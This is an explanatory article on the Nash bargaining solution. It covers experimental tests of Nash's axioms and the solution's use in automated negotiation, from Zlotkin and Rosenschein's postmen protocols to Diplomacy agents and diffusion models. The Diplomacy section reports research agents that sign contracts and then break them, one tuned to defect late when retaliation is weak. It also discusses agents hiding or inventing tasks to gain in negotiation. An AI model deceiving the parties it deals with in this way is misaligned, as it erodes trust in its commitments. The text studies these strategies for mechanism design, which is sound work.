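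Scale invariance failed again. When one player's hens laid twice as many eggs as the other's and each player would keep 30 hens without a deal, the Nash solution was 75 hens each, but the most common agreement gave the more productive farm 50 hens and the other 100, so both players earned the same. Symmetry mostly held, as 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally when their positions were identical.

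Pairs that reached a deal shared out all the hens 99 per cent of the time, and Navarro and Veszteg count the efficiency axiom as confirmed. But 14 per cent of pairs reached no deal, which is itself inefficient. In most of these cases, the player with the worse alternative refused to earn less than the other player, even if the other's opening offer would have left both better off than no deal.

People are also less willing to sacrifice for equality when it means wasting a gain that one player could have without hurting the other. In one of Roth and Malouf's lottery games, player 1 could have up to 60 tickets and player 2 up to 30, with no trade-off between them. Kalai's egalitarian solution gives each player 30 and leaves player 1's other 30 unused. Of 19 pairs, 17 chose 60 for player 1 and 30 for player 2, and only one chose 30 each.

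The most surprising failure in the hen experiment was that of individual rationality, which Kalai and Smorodinsky had thought impossible to violate. Suppose the farms are equally productive, but without a deal one player would keep 90 hens and the other only 30. If they agree to take 75 hens each, the first player is worse off than with no deal. About a fifth of the agreements in this version gave one player less than their disagreement payoff. Players became less willing to accept such a loss as it grew. When equality cost the favoured player 17 per cent of their disagreement payoff, 32 per cent of agreements were equal in money. That share fell to 19 per cent when the cost was 44 per cent, and to zero when it was 62 per cent.

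Disagreement payoffs therefore matter less than Nash's formula implies. If utility is linear, the formula predicts that a player who would get one more hen without a deal will get half a hen more in the agreement. Navarro and Veszteg found an increase of about a tenth of a hen in most versions of the game, and about three tenths in those where an equal split would leave someone worse off than no deal.

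A rule called deal-me-out divides the money equally unless one player would do better without a deal, in which case that player gets their disagreement payoff and the other keeps the rest. On average, its predictions were about a third closer to the agreements than those of either the Nash or the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Binmore and colleagues derived the same kind of result for outside options in Rubinstein's game. Since the players could leave the talks at any time, their alternatives arguably were outside options, and Nash's formula failed partly because it used the wrong disagreement point. With alternatives of 90 and 30 hens, correcting this changes the prediction from 105 and 45 to 90 and 60. The correction doesn't reconcile scale invariance with the data, because the corrected theory still gives each player 75 hens when one farm is twice as productive.

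Navarro and Veszteg also report that 89 per cent of agreements satisfied midpoint domination, but their test is too lenient. It requires each player to get at least half of their best possible payoff, while the coin toss in the axiom would give them the average of that payoff and their disagreement payoff, which is more. In the version with 90 and 30 hens, every agreement passed the test, including those that left a player worse off than they would have been with no deal.

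### Does removing an option change the agreement?

The results of all these experiments were consistent with independence of irrelevant alternatives. Limits on one player's tickets or chips had no clear effect. Taxes in the hen experiment also had no clear effect when they applied only to earnings above what the players would have agreed on anyway. Taxes that started below that level reduced the taxed player's earnings by about 11 units, which is consistent with individual monotonicity. This result doesn't favour Kalai and Smorodinsky over Nash, because Nash's solution also satisfies monotonicity in those cases.

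Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency Versus Equality in Bargaining*, argued that the early tests were too easy. In Nydegger and Owen's game, the equal split also gave the largest total, so players had little reason to choose anything else. Galeotti and colleagues had 112 people in Norwich choose between a few fixed contracts for real money, with two minutes for each game. One contract paid both players the same. The unequal contracts paid one player 40 points and the other 120. Some games included both unequal contracts, and others included only one.

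| Points each from the equal contract | Pairs choosing it over two unequal contracts | Pairs choosing it over one unequal contract |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 95% | 93% |
| 70 | 83% | 91% |
| 60 | 79% | 64% |
| 50 | 46% | 32% |
| 40 | 4% | 5% |
| 30 | 7% | 0% |

If utility is proportional to money, the Nash product of the unequal contract is 40 × 120 = 4,800. The equal contract has a larger product at 70 points and a smaller one at 60, so every pair should choose the equal contract at 70 and the unequal one at 60. Instead, choices shifted gradually, and most pairs still chose the equal contract at 60. Almost none chose it once it gave neither player more than the unequal contract did.

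Under the independence axiom, a pair that picks the equal contract from three should still pick it after one of the others is removed. But over all 22 games, pairs chose it 40 per cent of the time when there were two unequal contracts and 35 per cent when there was one. Galeotti and colleagues explain this as a compromise effect, in which the equal contract becomes more attractive when it lies between two extremes. The effect is modest, it reverses at 70 points, and few of the individual comparisons are statistically clear. It is still better evidence against independence than the earlier experiments are for it, because here pairs had to give something up to choose equality.

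Some pairs settled on a fair lottery between the two unequal contracts, another solution that Nash's theory allows. The lottery is worth 80 points to each player on average, and many pairs held it by playing rock-paper-scissors over the chat. The loser almost always kept the agreement, although nothing enforced it.

### Can the theory be defended?

The lottery experiments gave players all the information the theory requires, and nobody needs much skill to find a 50–50 split. This weakens the defence that students with a few minutes and a few dollars at stake are the wrong people to test because Nash assumed highly rational and equally skilled bargainers. According to the slides, when players were unsure what the other knew, some patterns in Roth and Murnighan's results were consistent with equilibrium behaviour. The players may have been responding sensibly to each other's expectations, like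 Schelling's pair who settle on $80 and $20.

To test this defence, someone must specify in advance who counts as rational enough, perhaps professional negotiators with large sums at stake, and predict that they will ignore each other's prizes. Otherwise no experiment could count against the theory. The theory would also be of little use for predicting wages, since employers and unions are not ideally rational either.

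If the theory is read as advice to an arbitrator, experiments on bargaining cannot refute it, but only because it no longer predicts how people bargain. Its support then has to come from the axioms. An experimenter could still test whether the parties accept the arbitrator's decision as fair, but that would test a different claim from Nash's.

A third defence is that the utilities should include fairness. If players dislike winning less money than their opponents, 40 tickets are no longer worth exactly 0.4 to them, because the value depends on what the other player stands to win. Telling them the prizes then changes the bargaining problem, and an unequal division of the tickets may be its Nash solution. This is the most plausible of the three defences, since the agreements do move towards equal money. But as Roth and Malouf pointed out, no result can contradict a theory whose defenders adjust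 the utilities after seeing the agreement. The defenders would have to measure each player's concern for fairness in a separate task and use it to predict the bargain.

The estimates in Galeotti and colleagues' paper show how flexible such adjustments are. The Nash solution can account for the choices in one game if at least 46 per cent of people dislike inequality, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution can account for those in another if at least 29 per cent care about raising the other player's earnings. Without independent measurements, we can't tell from the data which solution is right. But adjusted utilities cannot explain the compromise effect if the value of a contract depends only on what it pays the two players. Evidence can therefore still refute the independence axiom under this defence, while a defender of scale invariance can attribute almost any effect of the prizes to a change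 in the utilities.

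## How did the Nash solution enter distributed AI?

In the late 1980s, researchers began to use Nash's theory to design programs that negotiate. The students in the bargaining experiments departed from the theory largely because they compared their own earnings with the other side's, but a program makes such comparisons only if its programmer designs it to.

They worked in distributed AI, which studies how several programs, called agents, can work together. A designer who writes all the agents can build cooperation into them, but this is impossible if the agents belong to rival owners. For example, the telephone companies AT&T and MCI might both save money by carrying some of each other's traffic, but each will program its computers to serve its own interests.

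Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, imagined engineers from such companies meeting to agree on public rules for their agents. The engineers would want agreements that waste nothing, rules that treat every company's agents alike, and a procedure that needs little computation and no central computer. Above all, they would want a stable strategy, meaning that no company could profit by secretly replacing it. Without stability, the engineers would build agents to exploit those that followed the agreed strategy.

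Game theory suits this problem well. It assumes that a player chooses a complete strategy before the game and then follows it, as nearly every program does, though few people do. A designer can also write down an agent's utility function, so nobody has to infer it from choices among lotteries.

### What the papers cite

*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) was the first paper to apply Zeuthen's and Harsanyi's ideas in this way. It cites Harsanyi's 1977 book on rational behaviour, Luce and Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957) and Roth's *Axiomatic Models of Bargaining* (1979), but no paper by Nash. Nash's name appears only with the definition of equilibrium, and Harsanyi's appears with the central theorem. The Nash solution therefore seems to have reached distributed AI mainly through later books and Harsanyi's work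 on Zeuthen.

By 1996, Zlotkin and Rosenschein were citing Nash and Zeuthen directly and listing Nash's axioms. They accepted Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance in some form, but did not assume independence of irrelevant alternatives. They also dropped Nash's requirement that the feasible set be convex, because agents often share out tasks that cannot be split. Nash's proof does not apply without independence and convexity, and they used his solution only as a reasonable outcome. According to Hebrew University, where Rosenschein worked, his book with Zlotkin, *Rules of Encounter* (1994), is the most cited publication from the university's early research on multi-agent systems.

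### The postmen problem

The 1989 paper describes two postmen, here called Ann and Bob, who meet at the post office. Each has a bag of letters to deliver and must then return. Their work is counted in metres walked, and carrying letters adds nothing to it. If Ann will pass a house for which Bob has a letter, she can take the letter and save him the walk.

Let c(L) be the length of the shortest round trip that delivers a set of letters L. A deal divides all the letters into a set for Ann and a set for Bob. If Ann started with L and the deal gives her D, her utility is the walking she saves,

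c(L) − c(D).

If the two postmen don't agree, each delivers his own letters and saves nothing. This outcome, the conflict deal, puts the disagreement point at (0, 0). The negotiation set, a term from Harsanyi, contains every deal that is Pareto optimal and leaves neither postman worse off than the conflict deal. It is never empty, but it may consist of a few scattered points because letters can't be divided.

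Ann and Bob negotiate under rules that the two researchers later named the monotonic concession protocol.

1. In each round, both agents propose a deal from the negotiation set at the same time.
2. An agent may repeat its last proposal or make one that is better for the other side. It may not retreat.
3. The talks succeed when one agent's proposal gives the other at least as much as the other is asking for. If both proposals do so, the one with the larger Nash product wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.
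4. If both agents repeat their proposals in the same round, the talks end with the conflict deal.

With a finite number of possible deals, the talks must end, but these rules allow many outcomes. *Spieltheorie in Multiagentensystemen*, a set of German lecture notes on game theory, gives an example in which two agents must each carry out the same five tasks, and each task takes one unit of effort. They need to do each task only once between them, so they can save five units in total. If one agent demands all the savings and never concedes, the other can do no better than concede step by step until it gets none of them. These strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

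The agents therefore also need a strategy, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein took one from Zeuthen. Each agent first proposes the deal that is best for itself. It then follows Zeuthen's rule, making the smallest concession that leaves the other agent to concede next. In the example with five tasks, two agents using this strategy negotiate as follows. Each pair of numbers gives the savings of agents 1 and 2.

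| Round | Agent 1 proposes | Agent 2 proposes | Risk limit of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4, 1 | 1, 4 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 3, 2 | – |

In the last round each agent offers the other more than the other is asking for. Both proposals have a product of 6, so the agents toss a coin. An opponent that never concedes gains nothing against this strategy. Agent 1 would concede once, from 5 to 4, but would then have the higher risk limit and stop conceding, so the talks would fail.

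Zlotkin and Rosenschein credit Harsanyi with the theorem that two such agents end at a deal with the largest Nash product in the negotiation set. The theorem holds even though the deals are scattered. An agent skips any deal whose product is smaller than that of the proposal it is answering, because such a deal would not pass the turn to the other agent.

### The tied last round

The strategy has the flaw that Endriss noted in Zeuthen's rule. It appears most clearly when Ann and Bob each have one letter for the same house, a round trip of 10 metres. Only two deals are Pareto optimal: Ann takes both letters or Bob does. Each first proposes that the other go. Their risk limits are equal, so both concede, and they toss a coin. Each expects to save 5 metres.

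But if Bob knows that Ann will concede, he can repeat his first proposal. Ann then takes both letters for certain, and Bob saves 10. The Zeuthen strategy is therefore not an equilibrium, and a company that published it would invite others to exploit it. If both agents do this, neither saves anything. Game theorists call this kind of contest chicken.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein repaired the strategy by having the agents randomise when they reach such a tie. Suppose the agents' positions mirror each other. Let H be what an agent saves if only the other concedes, and let L be what it saves if it alone concedes. In the symmetric equilibrium, each agent stands still with probability (H − L)/(H + L) and expects to save

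2HL/(H + L).

In the example with five tasks, H is 3 and L is 2. Each agent stands still a fifth of the time, and the talks fail in 4 per cent of cases. Stability reduces the expected saving only slightly, from the 2.5 of a coin toss to 2.4. The repair works worst when the agents have the most reason to fight over who concedes. With the two letters, L is 0, so the formula makes both agents stand still every time, and they always walk separately and save nothing.

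*Rules of Encounter* also contains a simpler procedure, the one-step protocol. Each agent makes a single proposal, the one with the larger Nash product wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. An agent's best strategy is to propose the deal it likes best among those with the largest product, since any deal with a smaller product would lose. This is stable and efficient, and in the example with the two letters, the expected saving is again 5.

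In the lecture slides *Bilateral Negotiation*, Endriss (2006) asked why anyone should agree to use such a protocol. Its rules already contain the Nash product, so the protocol assumes the solution. Agents would follow the protocol out of self-interest once their owners had adopted it, but the owners still need a reason to adopt it, such as Nash's axioms or the resemblance between Zeuthen's concessions and ordinary haggling.

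Letting the agents propose lotteries also removes the flaw. Ann and Bob can then both propose a coin flip to decide who takes the two letters, and neither has to give way at the end. Lotteries fill the gaps between the deals, much as Nash's convexity assumption did. Zlotkin and Rosenschein proved that the Zeuthen strategy is an equilibrium when agents may offer them.

One kind of lottery is always enough. In an all-or-nothing deal, one postman delivers everything and the other stays at the post office. This wastes no walking, because a single round trip for all the letters is never longer than two separate trips. Changing the odds moves expected walking from one postman to the other metre for metre, as a payment of money would, so the largest product comes from equal savings. If Ann's and Bob's own trips cost a and b, and one trip for all the letters costs C, Ann should deliver everything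 with probability

1/2 + (a − b)/(2C).

The postman with the longer round is therefore more likely to have to work. Sharing the letters may still be better if time matters, since two people can deliver them sooner than one.

### Hiding a letter

These calculations assume that Ann and Bob know what is in each other's bags. If they don't, they can begin by announcing their letters, but they may lie. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed that each can check whether the other carries out the agreed deliveries, but cannot discover a hidden letter after the negotiation.

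In their example, the post office and houses lie on a circular road 8 metres long. Bob has a letter for the house on the far side, 4 metres from the post office. Ann has one letter for a house 3 metres from the post office and another for a house 1 metre away in the opposite direction. Each would have to walk 8 metres to deliver their own letters, but either could deliver all three in one trip around the circle. If both are honest, a coin toss decides who goes, and each expects to save 4 metres.

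Suppose Ann hides the letter for the nearby house. Her announced round is only 6 metres, so she can refuse any deal in which she walks all the way around. Bob has to go to the far side anyway and passes Ann's other house on the way. Without lotteries, the only deal in the negotiation set has Bob deliver both announced letters. Ann then walks 2 metres to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6 metres.

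If they may use lotteries, the formula gives Ann a 3/8 chance of delivering all the announced letters. In that case she walks 8 metres and passes the nearby house on the way. Otherwise she walks 2 metres to deliver the hidden letter. Her expected walk is 4.25 metres, so she saves 3.75 metres, less than she would have saved by being honest.

| | Ann saves | Bob saves | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|
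| Both are honest | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ann hides a letter, no lotteries | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Ann hides a letter, lotteries allowed | 3.75 | 3 | 6.75 |

An agent can also invent a letter. Suppose Ann and Bob both have letters for two houses on separate roads, with round trips of 4 and 2 metres. If they are honest, a coin toss decides who takes which road, and each expects to save 3 metres. In Endriss's version of this lie, Bob claims to have another letter for a house much further along the short road, with a round trip of 8 metres. Ann will not go that far, so Bob gets the short road, walks only to the first house and saves 4 metres. With an all-or-nothing lottery, the longer announced round would give Bob a 3/4 chance of delivering everything and cut his expected saving to 1.5 metres. If the lottery chose Ann, she would ask him for a letter that doesn't exist. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assumed a heavy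 penalty for anyone caught in this way.

They proved that an agent can't gain from an undetectable lie if the agents always settle on the all-or-nothing deal, and conjectured that other lotteries would be equally safe. But a second example from Endriss's slides refutes the conjecture. Ann and Bob again have letters for both roads, and Bob hides his letter for the short one. If Ann takes the long road and Bob takes the short one, each appears to save 2. No lottery has a larger product, so the agents may well choose this deal. Bob delivers his hidden letter on the way and really saves 4, whereas he would save 3 by being honest and only 2.67 by lying under the all-or-nothing deal. The rules therefore have to allow lotteries and also specify which one the agents use.

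### From postmen to other tasks

The remedy depends on how the costs of different tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein applied their theory to task oriented domains, in which each agent has a list of tasks it could complete alone and the agents negotiate only about how to redistribute them. They distinguished three increasingly restrictive conditions on the cost c.

| Condition | Definition | Example |
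|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y) | Postmen |
| Concave | Adding tasks to a longer list never costs more than adding them to part of that list | Queries to a shared database |
| Modular | c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y) | Faxes, if only making the connection costs money |

If the postmen didn't have to return to the post office, even the first condition could fail. Suppose two houses are each 1 metre from the post office, in opposite directions. Two postmen would walk 1 metre each, but a single postman would walk 3 metres, because he has to come back past the post office to reach the second house.

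The postmen's travel distances are subadditive but not always concave. In one of the paper's maps, the best route for a short list of letters already passes a certain house, so an extra letter to that house adds no distance. The best route for a longer list doesn't pass the house, and the same letter adds 2 metres. An agent can exploit this by announcing a decoy, an invented letter that it could write on the spot if the other agent asked for it. It chooses an address that makes taking on more work appear to add a lot to its own trip. Even under the all-or-nothing rule, decoys can benefit an agent in subadditive domains, though hiding or inventing tasks never does if the domain is also concave.

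This is more useful to an engineer than a general theorem about bargaining. A designer of agents that share database queries could adopt the all-or-nothing rule and stop worrying about these lies, but a designer of delivery robots could not.

In a task oriented domain, agents never get in each other's way. In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein considered agents whose actions have side effects, which can hurt or help others. If a husband takes the family car to work, his wife cannot take it to hers. If she takes it to a baseball game, she clears the garage, where he wants to do carpentry. Each agent has a set of acceptable final states, and the agents negotiate over joint plans to reach one that suits both. Suppose one plan has roles that take 6 and 3 units of work, and another has two roles that take 5 each. If the agents draw lots for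 the roles in the first plan, each can expect to do 4.5 units of work on average, which is less than under the plan that divides the work equally.

If no state satisfies both agents, they may still cooperate to some extent. To allow for this, Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave each agent's goal a worth, the most work the agent would do to achieve it. An agent can misstate this number, so they compared a strict and a more tolerant way of handling such claims, and found the strict one more stable but less efficient. In worth oriented domains, the most general class, agents assign a value to every possible state and can compromise by achieving part of a goal.

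The paper also assumes that designers can convert different agents' utilities into common units, and that a given role is equally burdensome for every agent. Nash needed neither assumption, but the lotteries require the second because they divide the work by swapping the agents' roles.

### What counts as a concession to several agents?

A concession between two agents is an offer that is better for the other side, but with three or more agents, an offer may help one opponent and hurt another. Endriss listed seven possible definitions of a concession for this case and asked whether the agents could become deadlocked, with no agreement and no permitted concession left.

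| Concession | What the new proposal must do | Can the agents become deadlocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Benefit every other agent | Yes |
| Weak | Benefit at least one other agent | No |
| Pareto | Benefit at least one other agent and harm none | Yes, with four agents |
| Utilitarian | Raise the sum of the others' utilities | No |
| Egalitarian | Raise the lowest of the others' utilities | Yes |
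| Nash | Raise the product of the others' utilities | Only if some deals give an agent zero utility |
| Egocentric | Give the proposer less | No |

For Pareto concessions, Endriss first gave a three-agent example of deadlock, but withdrew it in *Errata* because one of the agents could still concede. *Errata* left open whether deadlock can occur. A four-agent example settles the question. It has only four possible agreements, and each agent has proposed its favourite.

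| Agent | Its ranking of the four agents' proposals, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 4, 3, 2, 1 |

If agent 1 switches to agent 2's proposal, agent 3 loses. If it switches to either of the other two proposals, agent 2 loses. Any switch by another agent also makes someone lose, so no agent can make a Pareto concession. Every strong concession is also a Pareto concession, so no agent can make a strong concession either.

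An agent can always make a weak concession, but it could alternate forever between a proposal that pleases one opponent and a proposal that pleases another. The other six definitions guarantee that the talks end. They differ in how easily agents can check that the others comply. When there are only two agents, each can tell from its own utility whether the other has conceded. With more than two, only strong concessions can be checked this way, because if a concession is not strong, at least one other agent gains nothing and will notice. No single agent can check a claim about the sum or product of the others' utilities without knowing each of those utilities.

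The link between Zeuthen's strategy and the Nash solution also weakens. One natural extension requires the agent whose proposal has the smallest product to concede. In an example from Endriss, three proposals have products of 45, 80 and 80. The first gives every agent at least as much as that agent's own proposal, so the talks end there, with a product of 45 instead of 80. Endriss noted that the example is somewhat unrealistic, because two of the agents did not start with their favourite agreements. The one-step protocol extends to many agents without this difficulty.

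### Conceding without knowing the other side's utilities

All these strategies require an agent to know the others' utilities, which rival companies would rarely reveal. A recent strategy, MiCRO (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), does not need this information. Dave de Jonge introduced it for two agents in 2022, and *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) extended it to more than two.

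A MiCRO agent lists all possible agreements from best to worst for itself. It proposes the next one on the list only if its opponent has made at least as many different proposals as it has, and otherwise repeats an old one. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for itself as the worst agreement it is currently willing to propose. With several opponents, it compares itself with the one that has made the fewest proposals. If it used the average or the highest number, two MiCRO agents could keep conceding to each other while a stubborn third agent held out for a better deal. Acceptances count as proposals, because otherwise the agents could repeat themselves forever.

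Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested MiCRO in groups of three against past winners of the annual Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, using ten scenarios from 2015.

| Agent | Average utility, out of 100 | Talks that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 81.4 | 93% |
| AgreeableAgent (2018 winner) | 80.5 | 98% |
| PonPoko (2017 winner) | 79.6 | 90% |
| Atlas3 (2015 winner) | 75.8 | 99% |

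MiCRO's lead over AgreeableAgent is small enough to be due to chance, but the evidence that MiCRO is stable is stronger. When all three agents used MiCRO, each averaged 0.84, and an agent that switched to one of the other strategies would have averaged 0.76 at best. Three PonPoko agents were also in equilibrium but averaged only 0.75.

MiCRO has the stability that Zeuthen's strategy lacked, at least against these rivals, but it is not designed to reach the Nash solution. It uses only each agent's ranking of the agreements, not how strongly the agent prefers one to another. It also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If we add a hundred agreements that one agent ranks highest and the other would never accept, the first agent can make a hundred proposals that are worthless to the second, while the second makes real concessions. The added agreements are never chosen, but they move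 the outcome in the first agent's favour.

### Negotiating when time is costly

The monotonic concession protocol pressures agents to concede by ending the talks as soon as neither does. Somebody has to enforce that rule, because both agents would gain from restarting the talks after a stalemate. The computer scientist Sarit Kraus and her colleagues built a different approach on Rubinstein's game of alternating offers, in which refusing an offer only causes delay.

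As Zlotkin and Rosenschein describe this work, the agents lose value while they negotiate, some faster than others. For example, a program that is already using a shared communication line can wait longer than one that needs the line to begin its work. These differences affect the terms of the agreement but, as in Rubinstein's game, need not delay it.

Kraus's approach therefore does not need a rule based explicitly on the Nash product, although it can still lead to the weighted Nash solution that Binmore and colleagues derived. Its designers have to know how much each agent loses from delay, whereas designers using Zlotkin and Rosenschein's approach need to know only how much work the tasks take. For postmen who settle everything before they leave the post office, the amount of work is easier to find out than the losses from delay.

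### Sharing networks and goods

Network engineers use the same formula to divide a network's capacity among its users, although the users don't negotiate. In 1997 the mathematician Frank Kelly proposed a standard for this called proportional fairness. An allocation meets the standard if no feasible change would make the users' percentage gains add up to more than their percentage losses. This extends the percentage test for the two-party Nash solution to many parties.

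Consider two links in a row, each with a capacity of 1. One long connection uses both links, and two short connections use one link each. If the long connection has rate x, each short one can have 1 − x. Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the rates,

log x + 2 log(1 − x),

which is largest at x = 1/3.

| Rule | Long connection | Each short connection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
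| Largest total | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Largest minimum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Proportional fairness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.67 |

Maximizing the total rate gives the long connection nothing, because that connection uses twice as much capacity as a short one. Maximizing the minimum rate doesn't take this extra use into account. Proportional fairness gives the long connection a lower rate than the others, but always above zero. It coincides with the Nash solution if each user's utility is proportional to its rate and no user gets anything without an agreement. If a contract guaranteed some users a minimum rate, the Nash solution would subtract that minimum from their rates before taking the logarithm, and the two rules would give different allocations.

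Researchers who study the division of goods call the product of utilities Nash welfare. Endriss describes it as a compromise that rewards both a larger total and a more equal distribution. In 2016 Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues studied items that people cannot split, assuming that each person values a bundle at the sum of its items' values. They proved that when an allocation maximizes Nash welfare, nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own once one suitably chosen item is removed from the other person's bundle.

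If every division leaves someone with zero utility, as when three people share two items, the product of utilities is always zero and can't be used to choose between divisions. Caragiannis and colleagues therefore first give positive utility to as many people as possible, then maximise the product of those people's utilities.

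## How do learning and language-model agents use the Nash solution, and do they reach it?

The designer of a postmen's negotiation can calculate how much walking each deal would save. Agents that learn a game by playing it, and language models that negotiate in ordinary language, seldom start with these values, so someone has to estimate what each party would gain. Researchers have used the Nash solution with these agents in three ways. Some make it the rule by which agents choose a deal. Others adjust a model until its output comes close to the largest Nash product. Many use it only to evaluate deals that agents have reached by other means.

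An agent may reach deals near the Nash solution even if it was built without bargaining theory. Applying the formula does not guarantee that solution, because the agent's estimates can be wrong.

### Contracts in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. A unit often needs help from another player's unit to advance, so the players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once. By 2022, researchers had trained strong agents for a version of the game without negotiation. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave such agents two ways to make contracts about the next turn.

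Under the simpler protocol, two players can only agree not to attack each other. Each proposes peace if it estimates from simulations that this will raise its own chance of winning, and neither uses the Nash product. Under the other protocol, a contract fixes every move that both players will make. A player may have more than 10²¹ legal moves, so the agents compare only a sample of the possible contracts.

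1. A neural network suggests many plausible moves for each of the two players, and the agent keeps the most promising ones.
2. For each pair of moves, the agent simulates what the other five players might do, and a second network estimates the two players' chances of winning afterwards.
3. The agent estimates their chances if they sign nothing with each other.
4. It proposes the contract with the largest product of the two gains.

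Each player then chooses one of the contracts it has proposed or received, and a contract takes effect only if both players choose it.

The third step is the hardest because a player who turns down one partner may sign with another, so the agents also simulate the other negotiations. They assume that each pair would pick its best contract. They then raise each player's fallback to what its best alternative partner would give it, and repeat the calculation. Suppose that with no contracts, player 1 has a 20 per cent chance of winning and player 2 has 10 per cent, but player 2 could reach 13 per cent by signing with someone else.

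| Contract | Player 1's chance | Player 2's chance | Product of gains if player 2's fallback is 10% | Product if it is 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 26% | 12% | 6 × 2 = 12 | None, since player 2 would lose |
| Y | 24% | 14% | 4 × 4 = 16 | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| Z | 22% | 16% | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 3 = 6 |

The better fallback changes the choice from Y to Z, so an agent that misjudges the fallback will propose the wrong contract even if it evaluates every contract correctly.

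Agents that could sign detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents with the same underlying skill, and agents that could sign peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often. These comparisons show the value of making contracts, but another rule for choosing among them might have worked as well. The seven players are also competing for the same victory, so any gain for two signatories lowers the other players' chances, and the Nash product does not include that loss.

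### What if agents break their contracts?

These results assume that players keep their contracts, which the rules of Diplomacy do not require. Kramár and colleagues built agents called deviators, which sign a contract, assume that the partner will honour it, and then make whatever move looks best. The deviators won two to three times as often as agents that kept their contracts.

One defence against players that break contracts, called deviators, is to stop negotiating with them, which greatly reduced their advantage. Punishing deviators worked better, with the punishing agent spending the rest of the game choosing the moves that maximise its own chance of winning minus the deviator's. When most of the players were punishers, deviators won less often than the punishers did. Nash's theory of threats requires parties who cannot go back on a threat, and these agents cannot because their programmers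 wrote the punishment into them.

A deviator can adapt by waiting. The researchers tuned one to play against six punishers, so that it broke its first contract only when the immediate gain was large and the others were too weak to retaliate. It kept 99.7 per cent of its detailed contracts and won only 1 per cent more often than the punishers. In the games where it broke a contract, it first did so on turn 93 of about 110 on average, and it won more than half of those games. Punishment is still not a fully stable defence, because it also disadvantages the punisher, so an agent that continues to learn may stop punishing.

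Later research increasingly studies language models that negotiate in free text, and it uses the Nash product more often to evaluate deals than to choose them.

### Choosing whom to practise against

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Li et al., 2023) uses the Nash product to decide which opponents an agent should train against. The method starts with a simple policy (a complete way of playing) for each player. It simulates every pairing of the available policies, records the average payoffs, and finds the lottery over pairings with the largest Nash product. Each player then learns a new policy that does as well as possible against opponents drawn from this lottery. The method adds the new policies to the pool and repeats the process.

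For example, suppose each player has a tough policy and a soft one. Two tough players fail to agree and get 0, two soft players get 4 each, and a tough player gets 7 against a soft player's 3. The lottery with the largest product of average payoffs lets each player be the tough one half the time, for an average of 5 each. The next policy therefore practises against an opponent that is tough in half of its games. To find the lottery in larger pools, the researchers maximise the logarithm of the product by taking small steps uphill, which works because the logarithm has no local maximum below the global one. The guaranteed error halves when the number of steps quadruples, provided that every deal is better than no deal.

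The test game was Deal or No Deal, in which two players divide books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other values each item. During play, an agent searches through possible continuations of the negotiation. A neural network estimates the hidden values, and the agent updates its beliefs about which policy its opponent is using.

When the best agents negotiated with people, the total payoff and the Nash product were about as high as when people negotiated with each other. But human pairs may themselves fall well short of the Nash solution. The finished agent looks for its own best reply rather than trying to maximise the Nash product, and the Nash solution affects it only through the opponents it trained against.

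### Guiding a generative model to the Nash solution

A model that imitates human negotiators will also copy their poor deals. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, tried to correct this with a diffusion model, a kind of network, also used in image generators, that turns random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in steps. Their model generates two numbers, the utilities that two negotiators should receive, from each party's fallback, budget and priorities.

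In the last 25% to 40% of the process, the method nudges the two numbers after each step, in a direction set by a formula with three parts. The first part rewards a larger sum of the logarithms of the gains, which is the logarithm of the Nash product. The second penalises any utility below the party's fallback, and the third penalises points outside the feasible set. For example, if the feasible set is a quarter circle of radius 1 and the fallbacks are 0.4 and 0.1, the numbers should end up near 0.79 and 0.61.

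The researchers used 25,000 synthetic problems and two collections of human negotiations. In CaSiNo, people divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip, and the other collection consisted of Deal or No Deal games. The table gives the average Nash product of each model's output as a percentage of the product at the calculated Nash solution.

| Method | Synthetic problems | Camping supplies | Deal or No Deal |
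|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to copy the data | 40.1 | 0.03 | 61.8 |
| Generative adversarial network | 39.6 | 0.00 | 68.4 |
| Diffusion without guidance | 24.3 | 5.6 | 67.5 |
| One correction at the end | 50.6 | 5.9 | 65.7 |
| Guidance at every step | 59.3 | 45.7 | 88.1 |
| Guidance in the late steps only | 99.5 | 54.2 | 88.7 |

In all three sets, the guided model always gave every party at least its fallback. On the synthetic problems, the timing of the guidance matters because early guidance interferes while the numbers are still mostly noise.

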